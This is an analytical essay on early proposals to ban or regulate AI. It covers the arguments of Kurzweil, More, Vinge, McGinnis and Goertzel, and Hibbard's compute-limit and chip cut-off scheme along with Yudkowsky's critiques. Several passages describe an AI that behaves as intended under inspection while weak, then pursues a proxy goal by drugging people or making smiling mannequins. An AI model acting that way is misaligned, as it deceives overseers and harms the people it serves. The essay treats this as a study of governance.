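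If dangerous research shares its tools and ideas with harmless research, a ban that reliably stops the dangerous part must also restrict most of the rest, in every country. Kurzweil concluded in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that only "a worldwide totalitarian system that relinquishes the very idea of progress" could do it. He did not expect such a system to arise, because knowledge was spreading into too many hands, and he thought it would probably fail to remove the danger even if it did. He argued that work would continue in secret and tend towards destruction, because the responsible researchers, on whom everyone else relies for defences, would have lost easy access to the tools they need. In 2000 he had warned that "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

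Kurzweil drew his evidence from computer viruses, whose damage he put at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He credited this to defenders who could study viruses freely, in an industry with almost no regulation. Biotechnology worried him more, because scientists who develop defences against engineered germs must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, while bioterrorists do not have to. This is a fair reason to speed up the approval of medicines, but it is weaker evidence about bans, because nobody had tried forbidding research on computer viruses and Kurzweil could only guess how much worse things would have gone.

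More had already answered Joy in May 2000, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that Joy's plan needed the agreement of six billion people, many of them desperate for the material and medical benefits of the new technologies, and he put its chance of success at practically zero. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. Adding force, he wrote, would only turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". He asserted this last point without defending it, leaving the argument about authoritarian control for a separate reply.

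More's worst case was a ban that only some people obeyed, which would disarm the responsible and leave power with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He went further than Kurzweil and concluded from this that open societies should speed up, because only the holders of the most advanced knowledge can defend themselves. He also held that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival. He thought mere survival was an inadequate goal and wanted an end to ageing and death, so evidence about how well bans work would not have settled the matter for him.

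### What Kurzweil would still regulate

Kurzweil called his alternative "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular dangerous designs while continuing to develop the field. He took one example from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. It proposed that nanotechnologists agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. Whoever runs the server can stop the copying by refusing to send them.

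Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulatory bodies, and in 2005 he described safety regulations as "essentially fine-grained relinquishment". He accepted narrow, temporary moratoriums like the one on gene-splicing in 1975. Biologists held off for ten months, until the Asilomar conference agreed guidelines on containment and banned certain experiments, and Kurzweil wrote that the field had reported no accidents in the thirty years since. He wanted the police to use computers to monitor communications, and he thought that by the 2020s governments would occasionally have a legitimate need to monitor software running inside people's bodies and brains. Although he feared totalitarian enforcement, he accepted a lot of enforcement himself, and he disagreed with Joy much more about how much research to forbid than about how closely the state should watch.

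Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science supported oversight without sharing Kurzweil's view of the future. He thought nobody knew whether machines would ever be intelligent. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), he rejected relinquishment for a different reason than Kurzweil did, arguing that people are bad at judging where a technology is heading and so have no sound basis for abandoning it. He agreed with Kurzweil about ethical guidelines and regulators, though he considered them partial remedies.

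Kurzweil's scheme did not extend to AI, because the broadcast architecture works only if the machine lacks the intelligence to get round it, and he thought a greater intelligence would always get round measures devised by a lesser one. For "strong AI", his term for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, he recommended an open market in which each small advance has to win acceptance, so that the technology develops within society and reflects its values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he added. He was less tolerant of regulation in a magazine article excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, warning that "highly restrictive regulation", as well as secret government programmes, would come with underground development and probably let the dangerous uses prevail.

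Kurzweil argues that banning the study of germs or nanobots is dangerous because it stops responsible people from building defences. This argument is weaker for AI if nobody can build a reliable defence against a hostile superintelligence, because a ban would then give up much less. It would still give up the chance that the first superintelligence comes from a company with customers to please. But customers can only reject a product for faults they notice, and they are poorly placed to judge what an AI will do once it is cleverer than they are.

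### Leaks and delays

A ban can delay a technology even if some researchers evade it. Underground researchers may escape ethics committees and inspectors, but they also lose access to open journals, colleagues and ordinary suppliers. Kurzweil's own examples show how much opposition can slow a technology. He blamed Greenpeace and its allies for delaying Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, by at least five years. He also complained that FDA approval held up new health technologies for five to ten years, and that a moratorium by transplant surgeons could hold up the use of animal organs. None of these was a worldwide ban, and the campaign against Golden Rice was not a law.

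Kurzweil could reply that such delays fall on beneficial uses and hardly affect terrorists. That is plausible for someone misusing an existing technology, but someone who wants to build the first AI smarter than any human has to do the research. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, observed that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous technical knowledge already in public. They thought the reason was social, because people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into working machines. They were defending open-source AI, including their own project OpenCog, and admitted that nobody could measure the effect. But the observation also weakens Kurzweil's prediction, since a ban would not give terrorists skills they lack.

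Other writers had more capable groups in mind. *Open the Future*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the transhumanists, warns that attempts at control drive powerful technologies towards "secretive government agencies, sophisticated political movements, and global-scale corporations". Organisations like these could do the research, but they also have budgets, staff and premises, and a government can find a global corporation much more easily than a hacker in a basement.

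Suppose open laboratories would build human-level AI in 20 years and the best secret project would take 35. If the open laboratories obey a ban and the secret project ignores it, the ban still delays AI by 15 years. It would cause no delay only if the secret project would have finished first anyway. However, the secret project now gets there first. If the open laboratories had a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the secret project has a 60 per cent chance, the ban doubles the risk, unless people use the 15 years to halve the second figure by working out how to make AI safe or by catching the secret project. The best point in Kurzweil's and More's favour is that careless builders may ignore the safety research. But that point is about how useful the delay would be, and they wrote as if there would hardly be any delay.

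Goertzel and Pitt conceded that an international ban which some countries flouted would slow AGI down "somewhat". But they argued that the work would shift to "rogue nations", which might care less about ethics, so a failed ban could be far riskier than no ban.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made a more general claim about inevitability, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposed that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If researchers neglect one route, he reasoned, general progress will eventually make that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

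Bostrom's conjecture contains no dates. He wrote that funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws that surround them. A ban that delayed AI for a century would be compatible with both the conjecture and these remarks. The conjecture also cannot prove that a permanent ban would fail. Bostrom named two ways it could be false, and one is that people might never develop some feasible technology even though research in general continues. A lasting ban on AI alone would produce that case, so anyone who cites the conjecture against such a ban is already assuming that the ban would fail.

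### Rival states

Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear" of it. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought the same competition would defeat rules built into the machines, because rules strict enough to be safe would make an AI less able than an unrestricted one, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous model.

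Vinge did not say who "someone else" would be. If all governments are in deadly fear of the machine, it must be a private group or a government that fears its rivals even more. Governments that fear both the machine and their rivals would all gain from an agreement they could verify, but Vinge did not discuss one. He thought people could influence how the Singularity began, and he recommended more work on human-computer teams, which he considered a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He did not, however, want funding for AI research cut.

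In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), who taught at Northwestern University, considered a treaty to regulate AI and argued against it. American forces had gone from ten Predator drones in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007, and he thought robots might do most of the fighting within 25 years. He argued that no state would give up such an advantage alone. He also believed that American power kept the peace for everyone, so if the United States abstained from developing AI, the whole world would lose and rogue states would have more reason to develop it. He concluded that it was impossible to regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth".

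McGinnis also doubted that a global agreement to ban AI would work. He cited Iran and North Korea as proof of how hard it is to talk a state out of nuclear weapons, and he thought international institutions could not verify even a nuclear ban. He argued that AI would be harder still to inspect, because many routes might lead to it, institutions no richer than colleges were already doing the research, and someone could do it in a garage. He also doubted that the oath Joy wanted scientists to take would work. He expected many to refuse it, governments to stop others from honouring it, and industry to pay well for breaking it. Even willing scientists, he thought, could not tell in advance which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

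McGinnis limited these conclusions, writing that prohibitions were certain to be ineffective "at least under current technology and current geopolitics". His case therefore describes the world of 2010, and it would need revising if advanced AI came to require something as conspicuous as a uranium plant. It also depends on his view that fears of human extinction were overblown, because a rogue state that gains a great deal from an AI that obeys it would gain nothing from one that kills everyone, including its makers.

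McGinnis wanted the government to fund friendly AI instead of regulating AI. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would review proposals, as the US National Institutes of Health does for medical research, and pick projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He doubted a prize would work, because officials could not define friendly AI well enough to pick a winner, and he thought they knew too little to write detailed requirements. He noted in a footnote that the Singularity Institute seemed to want no government involvement at all, whereas he thought friendly AI needed help to beat less friendly versions. He hoped friendly AI would then help guard against those versions and assess the risks of other new technologies.

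McGinnis's panels would still have to judge whether a project's safeguards were good enough. If scientists can do that for grants, they could do it for licences too. But a panel's mistake does less damage with grants, because rejected researchers can look for money elsewhere.

### Treaties and inspection

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had softened its position. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantages from it "would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce". In 2001 Yudkowsky had denied that humanity could make such a decision at all. The 2010 paper also called for research into international cooperation and ways of avoiding an arms race, because the winner of a race might be whoever gave up the most safety for speed. That risk is a reason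 both to want an agreement and to doubt that it would hold. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also suspected that powerful AI was mainly a software problem awaiting a new insight, which would leave inspectors with little to monitor.

That year, some of the institute's supporters discussed online whether independent AI research would stay legal. One thought nobody could stop it unless information technology went away. Another worried that a law would make the institute's own work harder. Several doubted the question was urgent, because legislatures seldom outlaw harms that are still hypothetical.

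Goertzel and Pitt gave the fullest account of why a moratorium was impractical. They considered separately the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik", their term for an achievement that makes the public and politicians think human-level AGI is close. Before then, they argued, governments would not know what to ban. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a rigorous test for progress towards AGI, and most industries already used commercial AI. They asked whether the American government would force search engines back to the standard of 1997, and how it would stop a hedge fund's programmer from secretly using machine learning where officials had approved only a linear regression.

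Goertzel and Pitt argued that after the Sputnik moment, the value of AGI would be too obvious for a global ban to hold. Some states might ban it, but others would press ahead, and AGI would arrive before diplomats reached an agreement. They allowed one exception: if there were severe bottlenecks between the breakthrough and human-level AGI, governments might have time to build a system of treaties like the one for nuclear weapons. Violations would be harder to detect than nuclear tests, as Joy had also admitted.

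The exception is wider than they implied. A treaty only requires AI progress to take longer than the negotiations, which could happen without a dramatic bottleneck. Their problem with definitions is real, but it arises because they imagined a ban on a type of program. A rule about something measurable, such as the size of a computer, would not require officials to tell narrow AI from AGI. They struggled to find an advanced economy that had slowed a vaguely defined and profitable technology over speculative risks. They admitted that policy had slowed nuclear power, but in that case lawmakers could define exactly what the law covered.

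More, McGinnis, and Goertzel and Pitt all used the example of nuclear weapons to show that treaties do not stop every state. Nine of the world's nearly two hundred states had such weapons in 2010. That record is a failure to someone who thinks a single AI could destroy humanity, but fairly encouraging to anyone who expects less harm from one violator or mainly wants to gain time.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

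Goertzel was inconsistent about whether humanity could stop developing AGI. In a 2010 essay on the IEET website, he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress: "It's just not happening." Earlier in the essay, he had listed a pause in AGI development among the choices people might make after studying early systems.

A year later, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) predicted that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see "a fantastic economic and political opportunity". Goertzel also doubted that Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment would work, because regulators were slow and people needed less and less money and skill to do great damage. He reluctantly proposed leaving enforcement to an "AI Nanny", an AGI somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force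 of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, and would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI, and in the meantime people could work out what sort of Singularity they wanted.

Setting up the AI nanny would require either one party to seize power or the strongest governments to cooperate more closely than they ever had. Goertzel thought the cooperation would be "a lot easier to come by" once leaders could see the risks. But leaders who were ready to give a machine police powers over the whole planet could presumably also sign a moratorium. He would answer that they could not enforce it, since he assumed humans would become less and less able to monitor technology. His case against a moratorium therefore depends on whether violations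 can be detected, and the ambitions of China and Russia matter less to it than he suggested. The nanny also could not operate until somebody had built an AGI above the human level, and a moratorium is meant to cover the years before that.

Goertzel believed that a strong enough enforcer could stop AI development. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents an AI nanny as a plausible way to postpone the Singularity, possibly forever.

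Whether rival states keep racing depends partly on what they expect to win. A state that would rather race whatever the others do will stop only under force or heavy penalties. But if each state would prefer that everyone stopped, and races only because it expects the others to race, then good evidence that the others have stopped is enough. The governments that Vinge describes as being in deadly fear are in this second position, as are Goertzel's leaders once they have seen the risks, but they have no way to check on one another.

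## The early case for regulation by limiting computers

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard proposed that governments check two things they could observe, how fast a computer runs and where its chips come from. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin-Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center and had written a book on safe AI, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Like Yudkowsky, he thought AI could end in disaster and that Joy's relinquishment would fail. But he thought unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it for three weeks on SL4 and a second mailing list for people interested in AGI.

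### Whose computers?

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute (SIAI) of ignoring politics. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He wrote that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would acquire them by reading the published work, hiring the researchers or buying the results. A government might seize the research and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.

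The owners would then choose the goals. A corporation would build an AI that valued profit, and a government would build one that valued political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments and an agency that monitored AI development, could make these AIs serve everyone else. He compared the rules he wanted to those for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He also complained that the institute's guidelines did not define words such as "valid" and "good", so a company could interpret them however it liked.

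Yudkowsky had worried that a lone hacker in a basement, whom no inspector could find, might build advanced AI. If Hibbard was right that the builder would instead be the owner of a five-billion-dollar computer, inspectors could find the builder much more easily, and most of the argument that regulation is futile would fail.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that enough computing power might let people create an AI by brute force without understanding what they were doing. Hibbard feared that an AI would do what its owners asked, while Yudkowsky feared that it would do something else and destroy the world by accident. He wrote, "There is nothing to fight over." He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones, and he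 found it hard to believe that a person with that much understanding would use it for something "small and mean".

That last claim is Yudkowsky's guess about character, and he offered no evidence for it. It also overlooks Hibbard's point that the researcher who understands the AI works for somebody else, who decides what it is for. Yudkowsky's case about accidents was stronger. But the disagreement matters less for policy than either man seemed to think, because both fears are about the same few machines, and inspectors would visit the same buildings in either case.

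Yudkowsky also doubted that rules could help. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He dismissed the idea of enforcing Friendly AI on somebody who opposed it with "No way. Not a chance." He listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required and rejected all of them. Hibbard (2003) responded to each one on 11 May.

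| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term"; an intelligent system understands the long-term effects of what it does |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power depends on computers and on efficient algorithms, and nobody will keep the essential algorithms secret from powerful organisations |
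| There is no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He asked where this came from, and pointed to what his book said about training young AIs and how AIs evolve |
| Anyone can make an AI do anything, and AI morality is an easy problem | He had never said that safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People expect officials to do this for nuclear power; it will not be simple |
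| Officials can understand which design choices matter to the public, and those conflicts of interest outweigh differences in the developers' competence | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for victory may kill many people |

Hibbard was right that several of these were not his views, and he answered the point about algorithms well. If the theory leaks to everybody who matters, whoever has the most hardware has the advantage, and hardware can be counted. His nuclear comparison was weaker, because inspectors can judge a reactor only with a theory from physicists that predicts when it will run out of control, and nobody had a comparable theory of an AI's goals.

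His reply on hard takeoff didn't say how fast he expected an AI to improve, which others on the list saw as the main issue. Schoon (2003), who defended the institute, wanted an AI that understood the reasons for its values well enough to reconstruct them, because in a rapid ascent "no regulatory guidelines will be able to help us". Hibbard replied on 16 May that values can be derived only from other values, so somebody has to state the first ones clearly, and powerful people would exploit any ambiguity. A week later Goertzel wrote that the key division was between people who expected a hard takeoff and those who expected AI to arrive gradually, since only a gradual arrival would leave time for regulation and careful review. His own guess was a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring.

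Hibbard accepted that diagnosis on 26 May and finally gave his timetable. He thought the first intelligent machines were probably decades away, because no current project had made real progress in connecting words to sensory experience or reasoning to learning. He expected the Singularity to take years or decades more, since even a very intelligent machine would need a lot of experience to develop good judgement. He conceded that if this happened faster than the public could react, regulation would be too late and there would be no point in worrying about it.

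### Replies to the standard objections

In the same message Hibbard set out three policies: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it with regulation. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely, and that a frightened public would never tolerate unregulated AI once machines began to surprise people. He put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe at "close to 1.0". He did not derive that figure from anything, and his argument relies on it heavily, because it makes almost any regulation look better than none.

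One objection was that government employees are too stupid to understand AI designs. Hibbard called this an ignorant prejudice and pointed to the Manhattan Project, which the government had staffed with some of the best physicists alive. He also wanted designers to bear the burden of proof by explaining their system until the regulators were satisfied. If some brilliant designers refused, he argued, others just as brilliant would cooperate. Putting the burden of proof on designers answers Yudkowsky's 2001 complaint about committees better than the nuclear comparison does, because a regulator who can refuse a licence only needs to recognise that an argument for safety is bad. But this works only if the regulator actually refuses when nobody has a good argument.

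Another objection was that regulation would slow the projects that obeyed it and let an outlaw finish first. Hibbard replied that outlaws would be slowed too, because they would have to hide their large computers, skilled staff and network connections. Governments could also outspend them. American output was then about $10 trillion a year, the federal budget $2.3 trillion and the defence budget $0.4 trillion, and he could imagine a federal safe-AI project on that scale. This is a stronger answer than any Kurzweil or More had considered, since they looked at what responsible researchers would lose under a ban and barely considered how hiding would hinder outlaws.

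Hibbard had less of an answer for countries that refused to regulate. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that the remaining non-democracies would gradually disappear, or that the democracies, being richer, would build a safe AI first. He had no special reason to trust the first hope, which was a forecast about world politics. The second amounts to winning the race to build AI, which was also the Singularity Institute's plan.

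He admitted that an outlaw AI might attack the world with nanotechnology, but thought such an attack could happen without AI, and that regulation would add little to the risk. Some objected that nobody can know what an AI is thinking. He replied that an AI's values determine whether it is safe, so regulators need to control only those. He also argued that if human regulators could not understand the designs of later AIs, the first safe AIs could design and check their successors. Both answers depend on the first set of values being right.

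### "Name one specific regulation"

That same day, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that every supporter so far had failed this challenge, and that he had heard many people call for regulation but never for a particular one.

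The challenge was fair, because Joy had asked for verification without saying what inspectors would look for, and Hibbard's own critique had called for an agency without describing its rules. In a message of 29 May, Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, law enforcement or security and that professionals would have to refine his ideas, then proposed a rule.

The rule would apply to any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. A machine would count as learning if its responses to the same kind of input changed over time. Hibbard suggested 10<sup>15</sup> for N, a rate that a single AI chip now exceeds. He wanted a limit high enough to leave ordinary computing alone and low enough to exclude intelligence far above the human level. He linked to a picture of a Japanese supercomputer centre running at 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations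 per second, and said that machine intelligence would almost certainly first appear in a place like that. His limit was 25 times higher, so the rule would not have stopped that machine. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they do not learn. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more power could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the programs.

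Every machine above the limit would need "human happiness" as its only initial goal. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to do whatever made that program report more happiness.

Hibbard then proposed two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. It might include private contractors and several competing designs, and would have enough money to draw talented people away from illegal work. In the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams and convinced the inspectors that the design complied. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews in both versions.

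To catch everyone else, Hibbard proposed using the chip industry. "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't," he wrote. The industry was already discussing a scheme called TCPA, which would build copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard had written an article opposing it, but he saw that the same method could enforce a limit on computers. Each chip above a certain power would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and would stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate.

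He set the threshold for a single chip at 1/1,000 or 1/10,000 of N, the limit of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At the higher threshold, 10<sup>12</sup>, anyone could own several hundred chips of that speed without approaching the limit. A second measure would forbid open sales of faster chips and reserve them for certified, inspected server centres. He thought ordinary users would lose little, since they mainly needed local computing power for pictures and sound, and most other computing was moving to central servers.

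Police would look for people as well as machines. An ambitious AI project needs many experts, and Hibbard expected some of them to inform on their colleagues because of bribes or quarrels. Treaties would prohibit the military use of learning machines above the limit, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate the national regulators. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also proposes a treaty with an international monitoring body.

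### How good was the enforcement scheme?

Hibbard's scheme answers the objection that Yudkowsky would make in 2008, that yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop. Laptops catch up with supercomputers only if factories keep selling faster chips to the public, and Hibbard proposed to regulate the factories. Under his sales rule, no laptop could have a chip faster than 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second unless the regulators allowed it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had pictured a halt to Moore's Law as a worldwide turn away from computing. Hibbard's proposal was much narrower, since factories could keep improving their chips as long as the fastest ones went to inspected buildings.

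Hibbard underestimated how restrictive the ceiling would be, though. He believed that the chip technology of the time would stop improving at about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, in which case the ceiling would hardly have affected anybody. But chips kept getting faster, and the ceiling would have denied ordinary buyers most of that gain.

The rule also had gaps. It limited speed, not total work, so a project running at just under 10<sup>15</sup> could do the same training as one at 10<sup>16</sup> by taking a little over ten times as long. Hibbard's definition of learning would exclude a program that had finished learning, however capable it was, although it would cover the machine that trained it. A lawyer could probably close these gaps, and Hibbard expected experts to make the real regulation much longer.

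Hibbard described three "wild cards" of his own. A new technology such as quantum computing might let anybody with $100 million build a device capable of 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second. Goertzel's AI project Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. Saddam Hussein might spend his four lorry-loads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and some AI designers, and build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

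The second of these is the most serious. A program that needs only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second is at one ten-thousandth of the limit, so a rule about large clusters would not cover it. The scheme therefore depends on advanced AI needing a lot of computing power, and even if it does at first, better algorithms could reduce that need over time. The consoles pose a different problem. Each performed about six billion operations per second, far too few for Hibbard to require the cut-off, but a million of them would together perform six times his limit. However, they would be very hard to run as a single machine, and an order for a million would be hard to hide.

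Hibbard replied to his own examples that no plan covers every contingency and that strategy must adapt. He also noted that humans would not have to enforce the regulation forever, because safe AIs would take over enforcement after the Singularity. A scheme that delays an outlaw AI by twenty years therefore succeeds if that is long enough to build a safe one.

He contradicted himself without noticing. On 26 May he had called a ban impossible because people could always build outlaw AIs, especially as the technology matured. Three days later he described how to stop anyone outside the government from building a powerful learning machine. If the chip controls work, a government could also use them to enforce a ban by issuing no certificates, and if they don't, they cannot protect the official project from outlaws either. That leaves only his political argument against a ban, that people want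 the benefits of AI and would not give them up.

He also thought that regulating that early would be counterproductive and that the political will for it would come only when machines showed real intelligence. That may be too late for his scheme, since chips sold before then would have no built-in cut-off.

### Happiness and Congress

Yudkowsky replied the same day. The passages of his reply that Hibbard quoted and answered address the goal and Congress but not the chip controls. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could satisfy the "human happiness" goal with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" whose faces the recognition program would count as happy. The AI would seem to work as long as it was too weak to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight against them.

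That last detail is especially damaging to a scheme based on inspection. While the AI was weak, pleasing people would be its easiest way to score well, so an inspector would see it behaving as intended. Inspections would find nothing wrong until the AI was too strong for the findings to make a difference.

Hibbard replied on 30 May that only a crude machine would behave like this. He argued that an intelligent one would learn that happiness involves family, food, freedom, friends and useful work, and would promote it over the long term. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". But Hibbard cares about his wife, while the AI in his rule is designed to pursue the output of a recognition program. It might understand that people do not want to be drugged and still drug them, because its goal does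 not reward it for respecting what they want.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued for years. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's AI would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) then explained why this was no defence. It retells a story, possibly apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a network to find camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Pentagon's, because every tank picture in the first set was taken on a cloudy day and the network had learned to recognise clouds.

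Any set of examples fits a huge number of concepts, and the AI may not pick the one its teachers had in mind. A superintelligence would also create things that were never in the examples, such as a molecular model of a smile. Whether that counts as a smile depends on what people care about, which photographs of smiles do not contain. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect definition of a human smile would be fatal, because the AI could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and start making copies.

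Hibbard (2012) gave up the goal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that an AI built to value people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and still maintained that the claim about smiley faces was wrong. But the error he admitted is close to the first half of Yudkowsky's 2003 objection, about the drug. Yudkowsky was right on this point, and it was important because Hibbard's rule would have required every powerful AI in the country to have a goal that Hibbard himself later rejected, and would have outlawed the alternatives. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of mistake in 2001 when he wrote about legislators and Asimov laws.

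"Democracy has known bugs," Yudkowsky wrote, arguing that they would lead to "predictable kills" and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one. In the longer version of the passage, he wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He argued that people who believed they had the voters behind them would not be humble enough to survive the Singularity.

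Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. He later added a note to his critique that compared the institute's supporters to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

Yudkowsky was right that a vote does not make a bad design safe. But Hibbard made his mistake as a scientist, with no involvement from Congress, and a private institute can make the same kind of mistake with fewer outsiders able to notice it. Hibbard's proposal shows the value of outside review, since he published it and a critic found the flaw within a day. The argument against democracy is decisive only if mistakes cannot be corrected, and in that case it applies equally to an unsupervised private team.

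In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, posed in May 2006 for the Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anybody enforce the institute's design without government action? A Friendly AI that controlled the world could enforce its own safety, but this answers the question only if the institute finished first.

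The enforcement scheme held up much better in the exchange than the goal did. A government could adopt the limit, the chip cut-off and the licensed server centres without saying anything about happiness. This smaller rule would reduce the number of people able to create an AI by brute force, the danger Yudkowsky himself had seen in large computers. It meets two of the three conditions in his challenge because it is specific and a government could try to enforce it. Whether it meets the third, by improving the chances of a safe outcome, depends on how people use the time it gains, because a limit on computers provides no method for building a safe AI. Yudkowsky also partly answered his own challenge when he remarked that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design.

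### Other proposals before 2016

Few other futurists shared Hibbard's support for regulation. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) protested that none of the speakers, except possibly Bostrom, was likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines. He thought the obvious person to invite was James Hughes, a sociologist and leading transhumanist. Hughes, a left-wing democrat in a movement with many libertarians, had argued since 2001 that the answer to dangers like those Joy described was regulation instead of relinquishment.

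Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, examined the argument about rival states more carefully than its supporters had. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) notes that opponents of regulation sometimes cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and discusses how AI differs from those weapons. An extended abstract by Shulman and Armstrong (2011) shows that some of the differences make AI easier to regulate and others make it harder.

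Shulman and Armstrong argued that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and none could disarm the others simply by being first. If AI greatly speeds up research, a lead of a few months might put a country many generations of technology ahead, enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. An accident during development could also kill everybody, including the winners. In their model of a race, the risk of catastrophe depends on how many competitors there are, how much luck affects their progress, how much faster they can go by accepting danger, and how strongly they prefer safe AI to winning.

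But such an agreement would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one, for much the same reasons Joy and McGinnis had given. Shulman and Armstrong thought verification would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers, and that sanctions might come too late, since a state that secretly built a superintelligence could ignore them. They suggested that early AI systems might later help enforce safety rules, if those systems had not already caused a catastrophe.

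A LessWrong discussion under the essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* shows how hard verification looked at the time. The economist James Miller imagined an American president who considers letting China watch the American AI programme, then realises that each side would show the other a fake and continue in secret. This would be easy with a team of twenty programmers. One reader reported that Shulman's paper suggested lie detectors as a remedy, but doubted that governments would accept them. Hibbard's approach suits this problem better, because a fake programme does not hide the chips that the real one uses. Later work is also more hopeful. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines workable ways to verify AI agreements, though he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

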